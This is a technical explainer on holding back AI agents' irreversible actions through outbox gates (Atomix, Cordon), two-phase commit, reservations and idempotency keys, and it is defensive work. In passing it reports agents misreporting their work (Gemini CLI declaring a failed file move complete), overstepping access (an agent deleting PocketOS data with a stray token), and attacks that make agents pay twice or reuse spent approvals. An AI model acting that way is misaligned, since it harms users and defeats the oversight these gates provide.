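1. The agent calls the mail tool. A gate, which is ordinary code between the agent and its tools, intercepts the call before it reaches the mail server.
2. The gate writes the message to an outbox, a stored list of effects that have not happened yet. Each entry holds the recipient, the text, an idempotency key and the status "pending".
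3. The gate replies "queued", and the agent carries on with its plan.
4. When the agent has finished, the system closes the list so that the agent can add nothing more.
5. The system checks all the pending effects together and finds that the date in the messages does not match the schedule.
6. It drops all 1,200 messages. Had the check passed, it would have released them to the mail server.

Some clauses of a postcondition concern several effects at once, so the check has to cover all the queued effects together. If the agent queues two payment orders for the same $4,800 invoice, each order has the right amount and account, so checking them separately would miss the duplicate.

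After a release, the agent's software still has to test whether the customers' servers accepted the messages.

### Drafts, timers and outboxes

Office software has long offered simpler ways to hold an effect back. They differ in what releases the effect, so they also differ in what happens if the check crashes or nobody does it.

| Method | What releases the message | If the check never runs |
|---|---|---|
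| Draft | A person presses "Send" | The message stays |
| Delayed sending | A timer runs out | The message goes out |
| Transactional outbox | The database commits the change that the message reports | The message goes out |
| Staging with a check | The check passes | The message stays |

Delayed sending, such as Gmail's "undo send", allows time for a check, but the message still goes out unless someone cancels it. For an irreversible action, it is safer to require explicit approval before proceeding.

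The transactional outbox solves a different problem. Suppose a shop's program has to store an order and email the customer a confirmation. If it stores the order first and crashes before sending the email, the customer gets no email. If it sends the email first, the database may reject the order. The outbox pattern has the program write the order and the message to the database in one transaction, so it stores both or neither. A separate process then looks for unsent messages and sends them. If that process crashes after sending a message but before marking it as sent, it may send the message again, so the entries need idempotency keys.

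The transactional outbox guarantees that every message reports a change that the shop really made, but it doesn't check the message's text. *Atomix* describes this pattern as the closest equivalent in production software to its own gate.

### Which effects Atomix holds

Atomix holds back only some calls, because an agent whose calls were all held back would receive only "queued" replies. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter, a short piece of code that identifies the resources a call touches and assigns the call to a class.

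| Class | Example | When the tool runs | What the agent receives | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A refundable hotel booking | At once | The real confirmation | Atomix runs a compensating action |
| Bufferable | A write to a local file | At commit | A note that the write is staged | Atomix discards the write |
| Irreversible | An email, a transfer or a physical action | At commit | A "queued" reply | Atomix discards the call |

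In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails the traveler a confirmation. The bookings go through immediately and the agent receives real confirmations, but Atomix holds the email back. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email. The hotel may still charge a cancellation fee, and anyone who looked at its system in the meantime will have seen the booking.

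An optional fourth class covers payment services that accept idempotency keys. Calls in this class run immediately, as they do in the reversible class. The supplier's $4,800 transfer belongs with the irreversible actions even if it has a key.

### When Atomix releases them

Several agents may be working on the same orders, and an email that was correct when one agent wrote it can be wrong by the time it leaves. Atomix therefore gives each transaction a number, called an epoch, that fixes its place in line. Each resource, such as a customer's order, has a "frontier". The software that coordinates the agents raises a resource's frontier to a given number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches the resource has committed or aborted. The commit rule is then:

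```
commit transaction T only if, for every resource r
that T has read or may change:

    frontier(r) >= epoch(T)
```

Suppose transaction 7 cancels a customer's order while transaction 8 prepares an email with the new delivery date for the same order. Transaction 8 is ready first, but the order's frontier is still at 7, so the email waits. Transaction 7 then commits, which raises the order's version number from 3 to 4, and the frontier moves to 8. The commit rule now allows transaction 8 to commit, but Atomix also compares version numbers, finds that transaction 8 read version 3, and aborts it. The customer never gets a delivery date for a cancelled order, and the agent can start again from the current state.

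In a simulated test, four agents tried to cancel and change the same orders. Without protection, they committed about five conflicting changes per run. Locking an order only during each call barely helped, because another agent could still change it while the first was planning its next call. With Atomix, the agents committed no conflicting changes in 100 runs.

None of this checks whether a delivery date is right. Developers can add that check to Atomix as a "pre-commit hook", a test of their own that runs just before release. In a small experiment with 22 invalid transactions, Atomix committed all 22 without the hook and none with it. A gate without such a test would delay the 1,200 wrong emails but still send them.

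### The test with invalid emails

The main experiment on irreversible actions used a workflow that ended in an email, with a real mail and webhook receiver that recorded whatever arrived. Before each email should have left, the researchers made it invalid by injecting one of five faults: a tool failed, the agent chose another of several plans it was trying in parallel, something it had read went out of date, the final check vetoed the transaction, or the run timed out. Each method ran 100 times with each fault, so it should have held back 500 emails.

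| Method | Invalid emails that got out, of 500 | Causes under which they got out |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | None |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 0 | None |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 | None |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 | Tool failure, timeout |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 | Rejected plan, outdated reading, timeout |
| Sagas | 400 | All except the veto |
| No protection | 500 | All |

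Sagas run each step at once and try to offset it later if something fails, which doesn't help once an email has been delivered. Checkpoint replay restores the agent's saved state and runs its calls again, including calls that have already had an effect. Try-Confirm-Cancel has each tool reserve an action first, then confirm or cancel it later. In a companion test, every method delivered all 500 valid emails, so no method scored zero by blocking everything.

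For any given cause, a method leaked either all 100 emails or none, so the percentages depend on which five causes the researchers picked. They show which kinds of failure each method can handle, but they don't predict how often a company using sagas would send a wrong email. The count leaves out cases in which the provider acts before the adapter has recorded the call, since no gate could have stopped those.

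Two older methods, Try-Confirm-Cancel and a locking method, also leaked nothing, so the case for Atomix over them is that it takes less code. The researchers had written special code for the email tool in both methods. In another test, where only the database had such code, Try-Confirm-Cancel let emails from rejected plans through. The researchers estimate that each tool needs about 50 lines of code for Try-Confirm-Cancel and 30 for the locking method, against 17 for an Atomix adapter. The difference hardly matters for a company with one payment tool and one mail tool.

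The gate was also no better than checkpoint replay at ordinary recovery. When the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail in a set of retail tasks, Atomix finished 57% of the tasks cleanly and checkpoint replay finished 53%. With 30 tasks each, that difference is too small to be meaningful. Staging is worth the effort mainly for actions that nobody can undo.

The 300 emails that leaked under the wrong label are probably the most important result for a reviewer. Atomix does not check the class that an adapter declares, so one careless line can switch the gate off for a tool. Naming too few resources is also dangerous because Atomix then misses conflicts between agents, while naming too many only makes the agents wait longer.

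### Cordon and the route from a secret to a message

A pending message can look harmless until someone traces where its contents came from. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage by reading a log that happens to contain an access key, summarizing the log, and drafting a message to the team's chat channel. Each call is reasonable by itself, but the summary may contain the key in a form that a filter looking for the exact key would miss.

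Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction with three phases. While the agent prepares, Cordon makes its file changes in a separate shadow copy that only the agent can see. Outgoing actions go to an outbox, where each entry records the destination, the contents, the earlier results the agent derived them from, the permission it has, an idempotency key and a release status. Cordon then validates files, messages, permissions and origins together. If the task passes, Cordon moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the messages. Otherwise, it discards both. When a person has to approve something, the approval covers one action, one destination and a limited time.

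The tests used 45 risky workflows, which combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk: direct writes to sensitive files, the same writes hidden inside commands, outgoing messages that contained secrets, commands that sent out data derived from secrets, and mass deletions. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 beforehand, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

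In one of the deletion cases, a cleanup command stayed inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work, so a sandbox (a confined environment for running programs) would not block it. Cordon collected the deletions before carrying them out and detected that there were more than its policy allowed.

Chen and colleagues built both these workflows and the adapted defences themselves. Each kind of defence faced only its own five workflows, so 14 out of 45 is a combined score for nine approaches, and a company that used several together might do better. The suite also contains only risky workflows, so a system that blocked everything would also score 45. To check for that, they ran Cordon on parts of two ordinary benchmarks. Agents completed 90% of the τ-bench tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and they completed all the Terminal-Bench tasks in both cases. Cordon evidently does not stop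 agents from working, but its perfect score on the risky workflows needs an independent test.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, provide something close to one. They rebuilt Cordon from its description and ran it on 90 cases about agents' memory, 60 of which contained a trap such as a corrupted lookup result or an outdated note. The rebuilt Cordon completed between 58% and 67% of the cases, depending on the language model, and MemTX completed between 76% and 96%. This suite also favors its makers, since Cordon was never meant to assess an agent's memory, but it exposes a real weakness. If a faulty lookup has led the agent to conclude that a customer is owed a refund, a check that relies on the same lookup will release the refund. MemTX blocks irreversible calls while the agent still has uncommitted notes in its memory.

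Two of the failures that Li and colleagues report affect any outbox. In one group of harder cases, the agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. All nine systems in the comparison failed every case in this group. The agent running on GPT-5.5 had not recorded where the text came from, so a check of recorded origins could not detect the private content. In another group, the system correctly rejected an outdated change, but the agent tried again in a new transaction, where the change no longer looked outdated. The outbox should therefore record what it drops and why, and the next check should read that record.

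### When the agent needs a real reply

Well before agents used such gates, computer scientists worked out what the gates can and cannot do. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that sit between a program and the outside world. The simplest kind can only halt the program before it breaks a rule. An "edit automaton" can also suppress an action or insert one. Staging uses both powers. The gate suppresses the email when the agent calls the mail tool, and inserts it later if the check passes.

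They set two requirements for a good monitor. Every action it outputs must obey the rules, and if the program already obeys them, the monitor must not change what the program does. The strict version of the second requirement says that each valid action must go through before the program takes its next one. Staging breaks this version by design, because the agent moves on while the email waits. A looser version accepts a different sequence of actions if it has the same meaning. Sending 1,200 emails at the end of the plan instead of in the middle usually meets this version.

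Ligatti and colleagues note that the strict version is often the right one for programs that need an action to return a value before they can continue. Their model describes only actions, not the values they return. Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, addressed this with a model in which every action returns a result, even an empty one. Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, developed it into "mandatory results automata", which can change results as well as actions. A "queued" reply is a changed result of this kind, because the gate has to return something before it has the real answer.

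Whether "queued" is good enough depends on the next step. The plan's emails can be queued because no later step uses the mail server's reply. An email with a spare part's tracking number would need a placeholder until the held order goes through, as it would in a dry run. But a placeholder won't work if the agent needs the reply to make a decision, such as which other supplier to try after a refusal. The system then has to check and release the order separately, wait for the answer, and treat the rest of the plan as a new transaction.

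Other software can also misread the reply. ToolGate, for example, would reject "queued" if a payment tool's postcondition required a payment reference, and would then try the next payment tool. With staging, both orders would go into the outbox, where a check of the whole list could still catch the duplicate. The agent might tell its user that it has paid the supplier when the order is only pending. Cordon's model counts the agent's final answer as an outgoing effect too, so the system can hold that claim until the payment has gone out.

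### Waiting, and ways around the gate

The gate itself adds almost no time, about 8 millionths of a second per step in Atomix, but human approval is much slower. In the Cordon tests, the average task took 25.6 seconds without protection and 31.4 seconds when an approver accepted every request. Excluding the wait for approval, Cordon's runs were about a quarter shorter than the unprotected ones, so the wait must have been 12 or 13 seconds per task. Few companies have someone who answers that quickly, and a real approver might take an hour.

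Waiting can also do harm. A supplier may charge a late fee, a quoted price may expire, and the delivery date in a held email may change again. Delaying a correction can be especially harmful, as in Hawaii, where a false missile alert went uncorrected for 38 minutes. Each entry in the outbox should have a deadline, after which the system alerts a person instead of releasing the effect unchecked. The system should also repeat any check of the current state just before release.

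An agent that hangs can also block others. In a test that stopped Atomix's frontier from advancing, all 200 transactions waited, and none would have moved without intervention. A crash can also erase held effects. In tests that killed Atomix at four moments, no effect happened twice, but every effect that had not yet happened was lost. Cordon is designed to keep unexecuted effects pending after a restart. If held emails were lost, some customers would never hear about the new date, so somebody should compare the outbox with the delivery log after a crash.

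The gate holds only the calls that pass through it. Ligatti and colleagues list direct access to a device as one limit, because the monitor cannot intercept what the program does there. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had found an access token in an unrelated file. With a token like that, an agent that can reach the internet from a command line can call a provider directly. Cordon runs commands in a sandbox that blocks network access by default and sends any permitted traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards only approved connections. Cordon also rejects tools whose effects it cannot describe, or at least records that they crossed the boundary. The simplest protection is to give the bank and mail credentials only to the gate, so that a call that bypasses it has no authority.

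Even a complete gate can check only what is in the outbox. It can compare the date in an email with the schedule and the recipients with the customer list, but it cannot check whether a customer will misunderstand or resent the message. The AI Village's thank-you email to Rob Pike could have been held in an outbox for a week and still passed every check of its address and wording. Ligatti and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that a monitor may fail to enforce a rule that depends on information it cannot access.

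### A ledger that can reject its own result

All the checks so far examine a request before its result is known. Some systems can instead hold back the result until it has been checked. On Stacks, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together), a user can attach "post-conditions" to a transaction. These are postconditions in the sense used here, because the ledger tests them after the transaction's code has run and before the result takes effect.

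Stacks' *Overview* gives the example of a website that collects donations through a contract stored on the blockchain. A user wants to give 5 STX, so the website adds the condition that exactly 5 STX may leave the user's account. The user's wallet displays this condition before the user confirms. The contract is malicious and tries to transfer 100 STX instead. The Stacks protocol runs the contract, compares the outcome with the condition and aborts the whole transaction, so the 100 STX are not transferred.

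This works for the same reason as the check on the withdrawal inside a program. Until the protocol accepts the transaction, the transfer is only a proposed change to the ledger that can still be discarded. Stacks' *Post Conditions* explains that the contract cannot loosen the condition, because the condition is part of what the user signed. The victims of the wallet-preview attack had no such condition in their transactions.

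The protection depends on a setting for transfers that the conditions do not mention. Suppose the user has declared only the 5 STX.

| Mode | The contract also takes another token from the user | The contract also moves tokens between other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Deny (the default) | The transaction aborts | The transaction aborts |
| Originator | The transaction aborts | The transaction goes through |
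| Allow | The transaction goes through | The transaction goes through |

Originator mode suits complicated trades, where listing every transfer between other accounts would be impractical. An agent should need a person's approval to use allow mode, which lets a contract take anything the user forgot to list.

Stacks' post-conditions cover what leaves an account and how much, but not who owns it afterwards. Hiro, which makes tools for Stacks developers, warns that the conditions cannot guarantee receipt. If the manufacturer in the example paid its supplier in tokens, it could require that exactly 4,800 leave its account, which would stop a faulty contract from taking 48,000. It could not use a post-condition to require that the supplier receive them, so a payment of 4,800 tokens to the wrong account would pass the check.

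The ledger can also discard only what it holds. If a warehouse ships goods as soon as it sees a payment order, before the ledger has accepted it, aborting the transaction does not bring the goods back. The bank, the mail servers and the cutting machine in the example plan have no ledger in common, so if one of them fails, the others cannot withdraw their actions.

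## Getting several parties to commit together

Systems that share no ledger can still commit together if each can guarantee, before anything becomes final, that it will be able to do its part. Two-phase commit is a protocol built on such guarantees. In the first phase, a program called the coordinator requests a guarantee from every participant. In the second, it sends them all the same instruction, either to commit or to abort.

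Gray's *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978) described the protocol and credited an earlier work with its "first (only) public mention". UCSD's *Atomic Commit* (2009), a set of course slides, traces the first design to Nico Garzado, who worked at IBM on a system for Italy's social security department in 1971. Butler Lampson and Howard Sturgis of Xerox PARC circulated the first written version in 1976.

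In his 1981 paper, Gray compared the protocol to a wedding. The minister asks both partners whether they agree and pronounces them married only after both have said "I do". A participant can back out only before it answers "yes".

### The messages

Suppose the company's bank and the supplier's bank agreed to use the protocol for the $4,800 invoice. A successful payment would go as follows.

1. The coordinator sends both banks a "prepare" request with the amount and the two accounts.
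2. The company's bank reserves $4,800 so that no other payment can use it. The supplier's bank makes sure that the account is open and can receive the money.
3. Each bank writes its promise to disk.
4. Each bank votes "yes".
5. The coordinator writes "commit" to its own disk. This fixes the outcome, even if every machine loses power a moment later.
6. The coordinator sends out the decision. The company's bank deducts the $4,800 and the supplier's bank credits it.
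7. Both banks acknowledge the decision, and the coordinator can delete its record of the payment.

A bank has to record its promise before it votes. If it voted first and crashed before recording the promise, it would restart with no record of something the coordinator was relying on. Course notes from the University of Washington list what has to survive a crash: a participant's "yes" vote, everything it needs to honor that vote, and the coordinator's decision.

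The table compares this run with two that go wrong.

| Moment | Both banks vote "yes" | The supplier's bank votes "no" | The coordinator crashes after two "yes" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Commit | Abort | None arrives |
| Company's bank | Deducts $4,800 | Releases the reserved $4,800 | Keeps $4,800 reserved |
| Supplier's bank | Credits $4,800 | Does nothing | Keeps the account ready |
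| Outcome | The company has paid | No money has moved | Open until the coordinator recovers |

A "no" vote does little harm. If the supplier has closed its account, its bank votes "no", the coordinator aborts, and the company's bank only has to release a reservation. The coordinator also aborts if a participant does not answer in time.

### When the coordinator crashes

In the third run, neither bank can safely decide alone. The company's bank cannot safely release the $4,800, because the coordinator may already have recorded "commit" and told the agent that the payment went through. It cannot safely deduct the money either, because the coordinator may have decided to abort. Asking the other bank helps only if that bank has already received the decision or has not voted "yes".

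So both banks wait, and the company cannot spend the $4,800 in the meantime. Database designers call this blocking. When the coordinator restarts, it reads its disk. If it finds "commit", it sends the decision again, and if it finds no decision, it aborts. According to the Washington notes, network failures can block a participant for an arbitrarily long time, and no protocol of this kind can guarantee that a failed participant recovers without consulting others.

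One remedy is to stop relying on a single coordinator. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (2016), a summary of a paper by Gray and Leslie Lamport, describes their Paxos Commit protocol, in which a group of machines agrees on the outcome. A group of 2F + 1 machines can tolerate F failures, so five machines can still decide after two fail.

In an AI agent, the language model should not act as the coordinator. If it hung between the votes and the decision, every participant would be left waiting. Ordinary code can stop there too, but with a log on disk it can resume where it stopped.

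### What each participant has to be able to do

The protocol works only if every participant can guarantee that it can finish, hold whatever it needs until the decision arrives, and then carry out that decision. A database can do all of this because its change is still provisional when it votes, but the tools in the example plan cannot.

| Participant | Can it promise to finish? | Can it hold the effect? | Can it obey a later decision? |
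|---|---|---|---|
| A database that supports the protocol | Yes | Yes, by locking the records | Yes |
| An instant transfer through an ordinary web interface | No, the bank may refuse the order | No, the call that places the order also carries it out | No, the money has gone |
| A customer's mail server | No, it can still reject the message after receiving the text | No, accepting the message starts its delivery | No, it has no command for withdrawing the message |
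| A cutting machine | No, the blade may break or the cable may slip | Yes, it can keep the cable clamped | Only until the cut begins |

The cutting machine comes closest. It can report that it has cable, power and a sharp blade, and it can wait for a signal. But being ready is weaker than the guarantee the protocol requires, because a prepared database has already done the difficult part of its work and the machine has not started cutting. If the blade breaks after the other parties have committed, the machine can't make the cut, even though it voted "yes".

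An adapter cannot supply the missing promise. A developer could write one that answers "yes" on behalf of the mail server, but the adapter could not make the server deliver a message it then refused.

### Two irreversible effects in one plan

Suppose the agent's payment and emails are waiting in an outbox, and all pass their checks. The system sends the payment, and the supplier's bank credits it. The system then tries to send the emails, but the mail provider has suspended the company's account. The supplier has its $4,800, but the customers still expect delivery on the old date.

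The gate in *Atomix* releases irreversible effects one after another, so a lasting failure after the first leaves the transaction half done. The paper calls this a partial commit and acknowledges that the gate cannot prevent it. Software built on top of the tools cannot remove this limit, and the paper notes that several other agent and workflow systems have it too. The tools themselves would have to support two-phase commit or something similar, which ordinary web interfaces and mail servers do not.

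Triggering both effects at the same time would not help, since either could still fail alone. Reversing their order only changes which one might be missing. Some of the 1,200 emails could also go out without the rest, because each is a separate effect and the provider might suspend the account after the first 700.

The system can still limit the damage. Atomix retries a failed release a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects happened and which did not. Without that record, someone who saw only "transaction failed" might run the whole plan again and pay the supplier twice.

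The reviewer can also choose the order by considering what would happen if only the first action succeeded. By that test, the payment should go first, because the invoice is due even if the emails never go out, while announcing a delivery date that depends on unpaid parts could mislead 1,200 people if the payment then failed.

### Reserving first and confirming later

Some businesses offer a weaker promise, a reservation. *Atomic Distributed Transactions* (Pardon and Pautasso, 2014) shows how to combine reservations across separate web services using a method called Try-Confirm-Cancel. The same method held back every invalid email in Atomix's main test. In the paper's example, a traveler needs seats on a Swiss flight and a connecting easyJet flight, and either seat is useless without the other.

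1. Try: the traveler's program books both seats. Each airline holds its seat and returns a link to the reservation with an expiry time.
2. Confirm: if both bookings succeed, the program sends a confirmation to each link, and the airlines charge for the seats.
3. Cancel: if easyJet has no seat, the program cancels the Swiss reservation before the traveler has paid for it.
4. If an airline receives neither message before the expiry time, it cancels the reservation by itself.

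The airlines do not need to know about each other or the larger transaction, but they must accept repeated confirmations without charging twice, so that a coordinator can resend a confirmation after a crash. Oracle sells software that supports the same method, and Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* describes how cancelling a reservation returns the item to the available stock.

The expiry time solves the blocking problem, but it can leave only some of the reservations confirmed. In two-phase commit, a participant that has voted "yes" waits for the outcome however long it takes. With Try-Confirm-Cancel, an airline stops waiting when its reservation expires, even if the other airline has already confirmed. Suppose both reservations expire at 10:15. Swiss receives its confirmation at 10:14:59, but easyJet's arrives at 10:15:01, so the traveler has only the Swiss flight.

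Pardon and Pautasso state that their protocol guarantees all or nothing, but acknowledge that a late confirmation can break this guarantee and that a person then has to sort out the result. If every reservation has expired, their coordinator returns "404 Not Found", which means nothing happened and the agent can start again. If the results are mixed or a participant has become unreachable, it returns "409 Conflict" and can include a log of which reservations it confirmed. An agent that treats both responses as "booking failed" might book the whole trip again while still holding the Swiss seat.

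They also allow the coordinator to give up early if a reservation is about to expire. A reviewer can turn that into a rule:

```
confirm only if

time to confirm every reservation, including retries
    < time left on the reservation that expires first
```

All the checks have to finish before this test. If a person must approve the trip and usually takes an hour, a 15-minute reservation is too short.

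Card payments follow the same pattern. Authorization is the "try", capture is the "confirm", and voiding the authorization is the "cancel". A shop that tries to capture a payment after the authorization has expired may not be paid.

Reservations can also accommodate one action whose result cannot be guaranteed in advance. Suppose the manufacturer sells cable cut to order, and the customer pays by card. The manufacturer authorizes the card, which reserves the money without taking it, then cuts the cable and measures it. If the length is right, it captures the payment. If not, it voids the authorization or cuts another piece.

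This works if only one party hasn't promised to complete its action, and every other party's promise lasts until the result of that action is known. If the result is unclear, as when a bank sends an empty reply, the coordinator should keep the reservations and find out what happened before they expire. If two parties haven't promised, the second action can fail after the first has succeeded, which again leaves a partial commit.

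### Herstatt and the currency markets

Banks faced this problem on a large scale when they traded currencies. A trade of German marks for US dollars consisted of two irreversible payments, one in Frankfurt and one in New York, where the banking day ended hours later.

On 26 June 1974, German authorities ordered the liquidation of Bankhaus Herstatt, which had lost far more than its capital, according to CLS's *BIS Triennial Survey 2025*. The order closed the bank at 3:30 pm Frankfurt time. Other banks had already paid it marks that day and were waiting for dollars. Its correspondent bank in New York, which made dollar payments on its behalf, then suspended all outgoing payments from Herstatt's account.

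*Uncovering FX settlement risk* (Conway, Drehmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how banks then began to hold back their own payments until they had confirmation that the other side had paid. That was sensible for each bank, but if each side of a trade waits for the other, neither pays. Cross-border payments stopped, and the turmoil eased only after the major central banks signalled that they would supply enough cash.

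A lasting remedy took much longer. CLS Bank, which opened in 2002, settles trades by "payment versus payment", which means the final payment in one currency happens if and only if the final payment in the other does. If one bank sells dollars to another for yen, neither the dollar payment nor the yen payment becomes final without the other.

1. Both banks send CLS their instructions for the trade. CLS checks that the two match and stores them until the settlement date.
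2. On that date, the banks pay in what they owe through CLS's accounts at the central banks. In practice, each bank pays a net amount per currency that covers all its trades.
3. CLS applies three risk tests to each pair of instructions.
4. If the pair passes, CLS settles both sides at once on its own books, and the result is final.

*How CLS works*, by the Bank for International Settlements, sums up the principle as "you get paid only if you pay". If a bank exchanging yen for dollars never delivers the yen, CLS does not pay it the dollars. The other bank keeps the value of its dollars but still needs the yen, and may have to buy them elsewhere at a worse price.

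CLS settles both sides of a trade on books it controls, so it does not have to rely on two distant banks to keep a promise. Gray mentioned a similar arrangement in 1981, in which parties who distrust each other appoint an escrow officer to complete their deal.

Not every trade goes through such a system. In April 2025, banks settled about $14.2 trillion of currency obligations on an average day. About 36% went through payment-versus-payment systems, and another 54% used methods that reduce the risk without removing it. The remaining 10%, more than $1.4 trillion a day, had no such protection. When Conway and colleagues compare these figures with a 2006 survey, they leave out transfers within the same banking group, which raises the unprotected share for 2025 to 15%.

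| How banks settled | 2006 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment versus payment | 54% | 56% |
| Offsetting trades first and paying only the difference | 12% | 23% |
| Accounts where the dealer controls the timing | 3% | 5% |
| No protection | 32% | 15% |
| Unprotected amount per day | $1.28 trillion | $1.42 trillion |

The unprotected share has more than halved, mainly because banks now offset more trades against each other before paying. But the market has grown so much that the amount at risk each day is about 11% larger than in 2006.

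About a quarter of the unprotected amount, $347 billion a day, could have gone through a payment-versus-payment system. Some of those trades may have missed the system's cutoff time. For the rest of the unprotected amount, the most common obstacle was that the other party had no access to such a system. Other trades involved a currency pair or trade type that the system did not handle, and same-day trades are generally too fast for it. An agent's payment to a small supplier would face the same obstacles, because a shared commit requires both sides to belong to the system and have time to prepare.

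### A wrong payment can still commit

Two-phase commit guarantees that all participants finish or none do, but not that the action they finish is the right one. Suppose the agent again asks for $48,000 instead of $4,800, and the account holds enough. The company's bank can reserve the money and the supplier's bank can receive it, so both vote "yes". The coordinator commits, and the company overpays even though every message arrives.

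A "yes" from a bank means only that the bank can carry out the request. CLS's matching step also catches a typing error by one bank, because the two banks' instructions then differ. But if both banks entered the same wrong amount, CLS would settle it. Citibank's mistaken transfer had all three of its approvals, so even a unanimous vote can miss an error if the voters don't compare the details that would reveal it.

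The way to include correctness is to give the check a vote. The company can add a third participant, a small program that reads its purchase records:

```
on "prepare" (invoice, account, amount):

    lock the invoice record

    if   amount = amount due
    and  account = account on file for the supplier
    and  no other payment for this invoice is complete, pending or unknown
         write the promise to disk and vote YES

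    otherwise
         unlock the record and vote NO
```

For the $48,000 request, this program votes "no", and the company's bank releases the money it had reserved. If the program crashes before voting, the coordinator also aborts, so the payment can't go through unless the check finishes.

Without the lock, an employee could correct the amount due in the record between the vote and the decision, and the coordinator would commit a payment that no longer matched the records. The program has to keep the record locked until it receives the outcome, so it can block like any other participant.

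After the commit, the agent's software still has to test whether the supplier's bank has credited the account. In an ordinary instant transfer, the bank does not vote. The company can still require a "yes" from its own program before it sends the order, but it has no promise from the bank that the payment will succeed.

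## Retrying and compensating after the check has failed

When the check after an instant transfer fails, the agent's software can send the payment again, try to get the money back, or wait. Any of these can make things worse if the software has incorrect information about the first payment, so it has to check what happened to that payment before doing anything else.

### Finding out what happened

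For the supplier's $4,800 invoice, there are three possibilities.

| What happened | Example | What to do | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | The bank rejects the order because the account number is invalid | Correct the number and send the order again | Continuing as if the supplier had the money |
| Wrong effect | The supplier receives $48,000 | Ask for the extra $43,200 back | Sending the correct amount as well |
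| Unknown | The bank's reply never arrives | Look up the payment | Paying again or asking for the money back |

*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) describes an agent system called Praxa that sends a request and then labels its effect "verified", "failed" or "uncertain". After a timeout, the effect is uncertain until Praxa finds evidence that doesn't merely repeat the first reply, for example by reading the provider's records. If those records are inconclusive, the effect remains labelled "uncertain".

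The labels are useful, but there is little evidence that the system built around them helps agents finish their tasks. In a pilot on command-line tasks, agents with a verification and recovery layer passed 17 of 36 trials, the same as the baseline, but used 37% more input tokens and 51% more output tokens.

For the payment, the procedure could be:

1. Pause every later step that relies on the payment.
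2. Look it up at the bank by its reference.
3. If the bank shows the right payment, record it and continue.
4. If the bank confirms that it rejected the order, fix the cause and retry.
5. If the bank shows a wrong payment, start the compensating action.
6. If the answer is still unclear at a set deadline, give a person the reference, the amount and the time of the order.

When the bank replies "no such payment", the order may still be waiting in a queue. The software can take the reply as proof that nothing happened only if the bank guarantees that an order missing from its records at that point will never go through.

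### The files that Gemini lost

The agent's memory of its own actions is poor evidence. In *Remediation*, Jack Vanlightly (2025) describes a case in which a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to rename a folder and move its files into a new subfolder.

1. The agent tried to create the subfolder. The command failed, but the agent believed it had succeeded.
2. The agent moved each file to the missing subfolder and lost the files one by one. The likely reason is that moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can simply rename it, so each file overwrites the one before.
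3. The agent listed the original folder, found no files there and declared this stage complete.

The agent checked the postcondition "the original folder is empty", which was true but would have been true whether the files had been moved or deleted. A better check would compare the new folder with a list saved beforehand and require every file to be there with its old contents. Checking that the subfolder existed right after the first command would have been better still, because the files were untouched at that point.

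When the user asked the agent to reverse the move, it looked for the files in a place that had never existed. Vanlightly doubts that an agent so wrong about the actual state of the files should attempt a repair. He recommends safeguards that don't depend on the agent, such as a log written before each operation, older versions of files and read-only backups, because without them there may be nothing left to restore.

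### Retrying with an idempotency key

Suppose the bank pays the supplier but its reply gets lost. If the software simply sends the order again, the bank receives a second valid order and pays another $4,800. An idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request, lets the bank recognize the repeat.

1. Before the first attempt, the software creates a key and saves it with the amount and the account number.
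2. It sends the order with the key.
3. The bank pays and stores the key with its reply.
4. The reply gets lost.
5. The software sends the same order with the same key.
6. The bank finds the key and returns the stored reply without paying again.

The bank has to support idempotency keys, and the software should account for how long the bank keeps them. If the software retries after the bank has deleted the key, the bank will treat the retry as a new payment. Some providers also store rejections, so a corrected order may need a new key. The software should issue one only after the provider has confirmed that the first order had no effect.

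An idempotency key can't repair a wrong payment. If the first order was for $48,000 instead of $4,800, resending it with the correct amount and the same key might produce an error or the original response, but it won't return the difference.

SMTP, the protocol between mail servers, has no idempotency key that every receiving server must honor. If the company's server loses the connection just as a customer's server accepts a message, it must either resend the message and risk a duplicate, or not resend it and risk that the message never arrived. Two copies of a message about a new delivery date are usually better than none. If a payment has no key and no record to look up, the software should stop and let a person decide.

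### When a restored agent pays again

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state that it can return to after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint erases the agent's memory of whatever it did after that checkpoint. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can defeat an idempotency key.

In one example, a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent generates a random reference and makes the transfer. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a new random reference. The bank finds no earlier transfer with that reference, so it processes the payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total. He could repeat the trick, and each payment would look legitimate by itself.

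Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank, using the coding tool Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. All 10 runs that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. They placed each checkpoint just before the payment, so the result shows that a restore can cause a duplicate, but not how often this happens in practice.

Rewinding an agent can also restore an approval it has already used. A manager might approve deleting one customer's data by issuing a single-use token. If an employee then rewinds the agent to the moment before the deletion, the agent holds the token again and can use it to delete another customer's data. This worked in both trials where the server checked only the token's signature, but failed when the server also kept a list of used tokens.

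None of the 12 agent frameworks that Zheng and colleagues surveyed ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Users had reported duplicate emails in one framework and repeated charges in another.

Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, would record every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the record:

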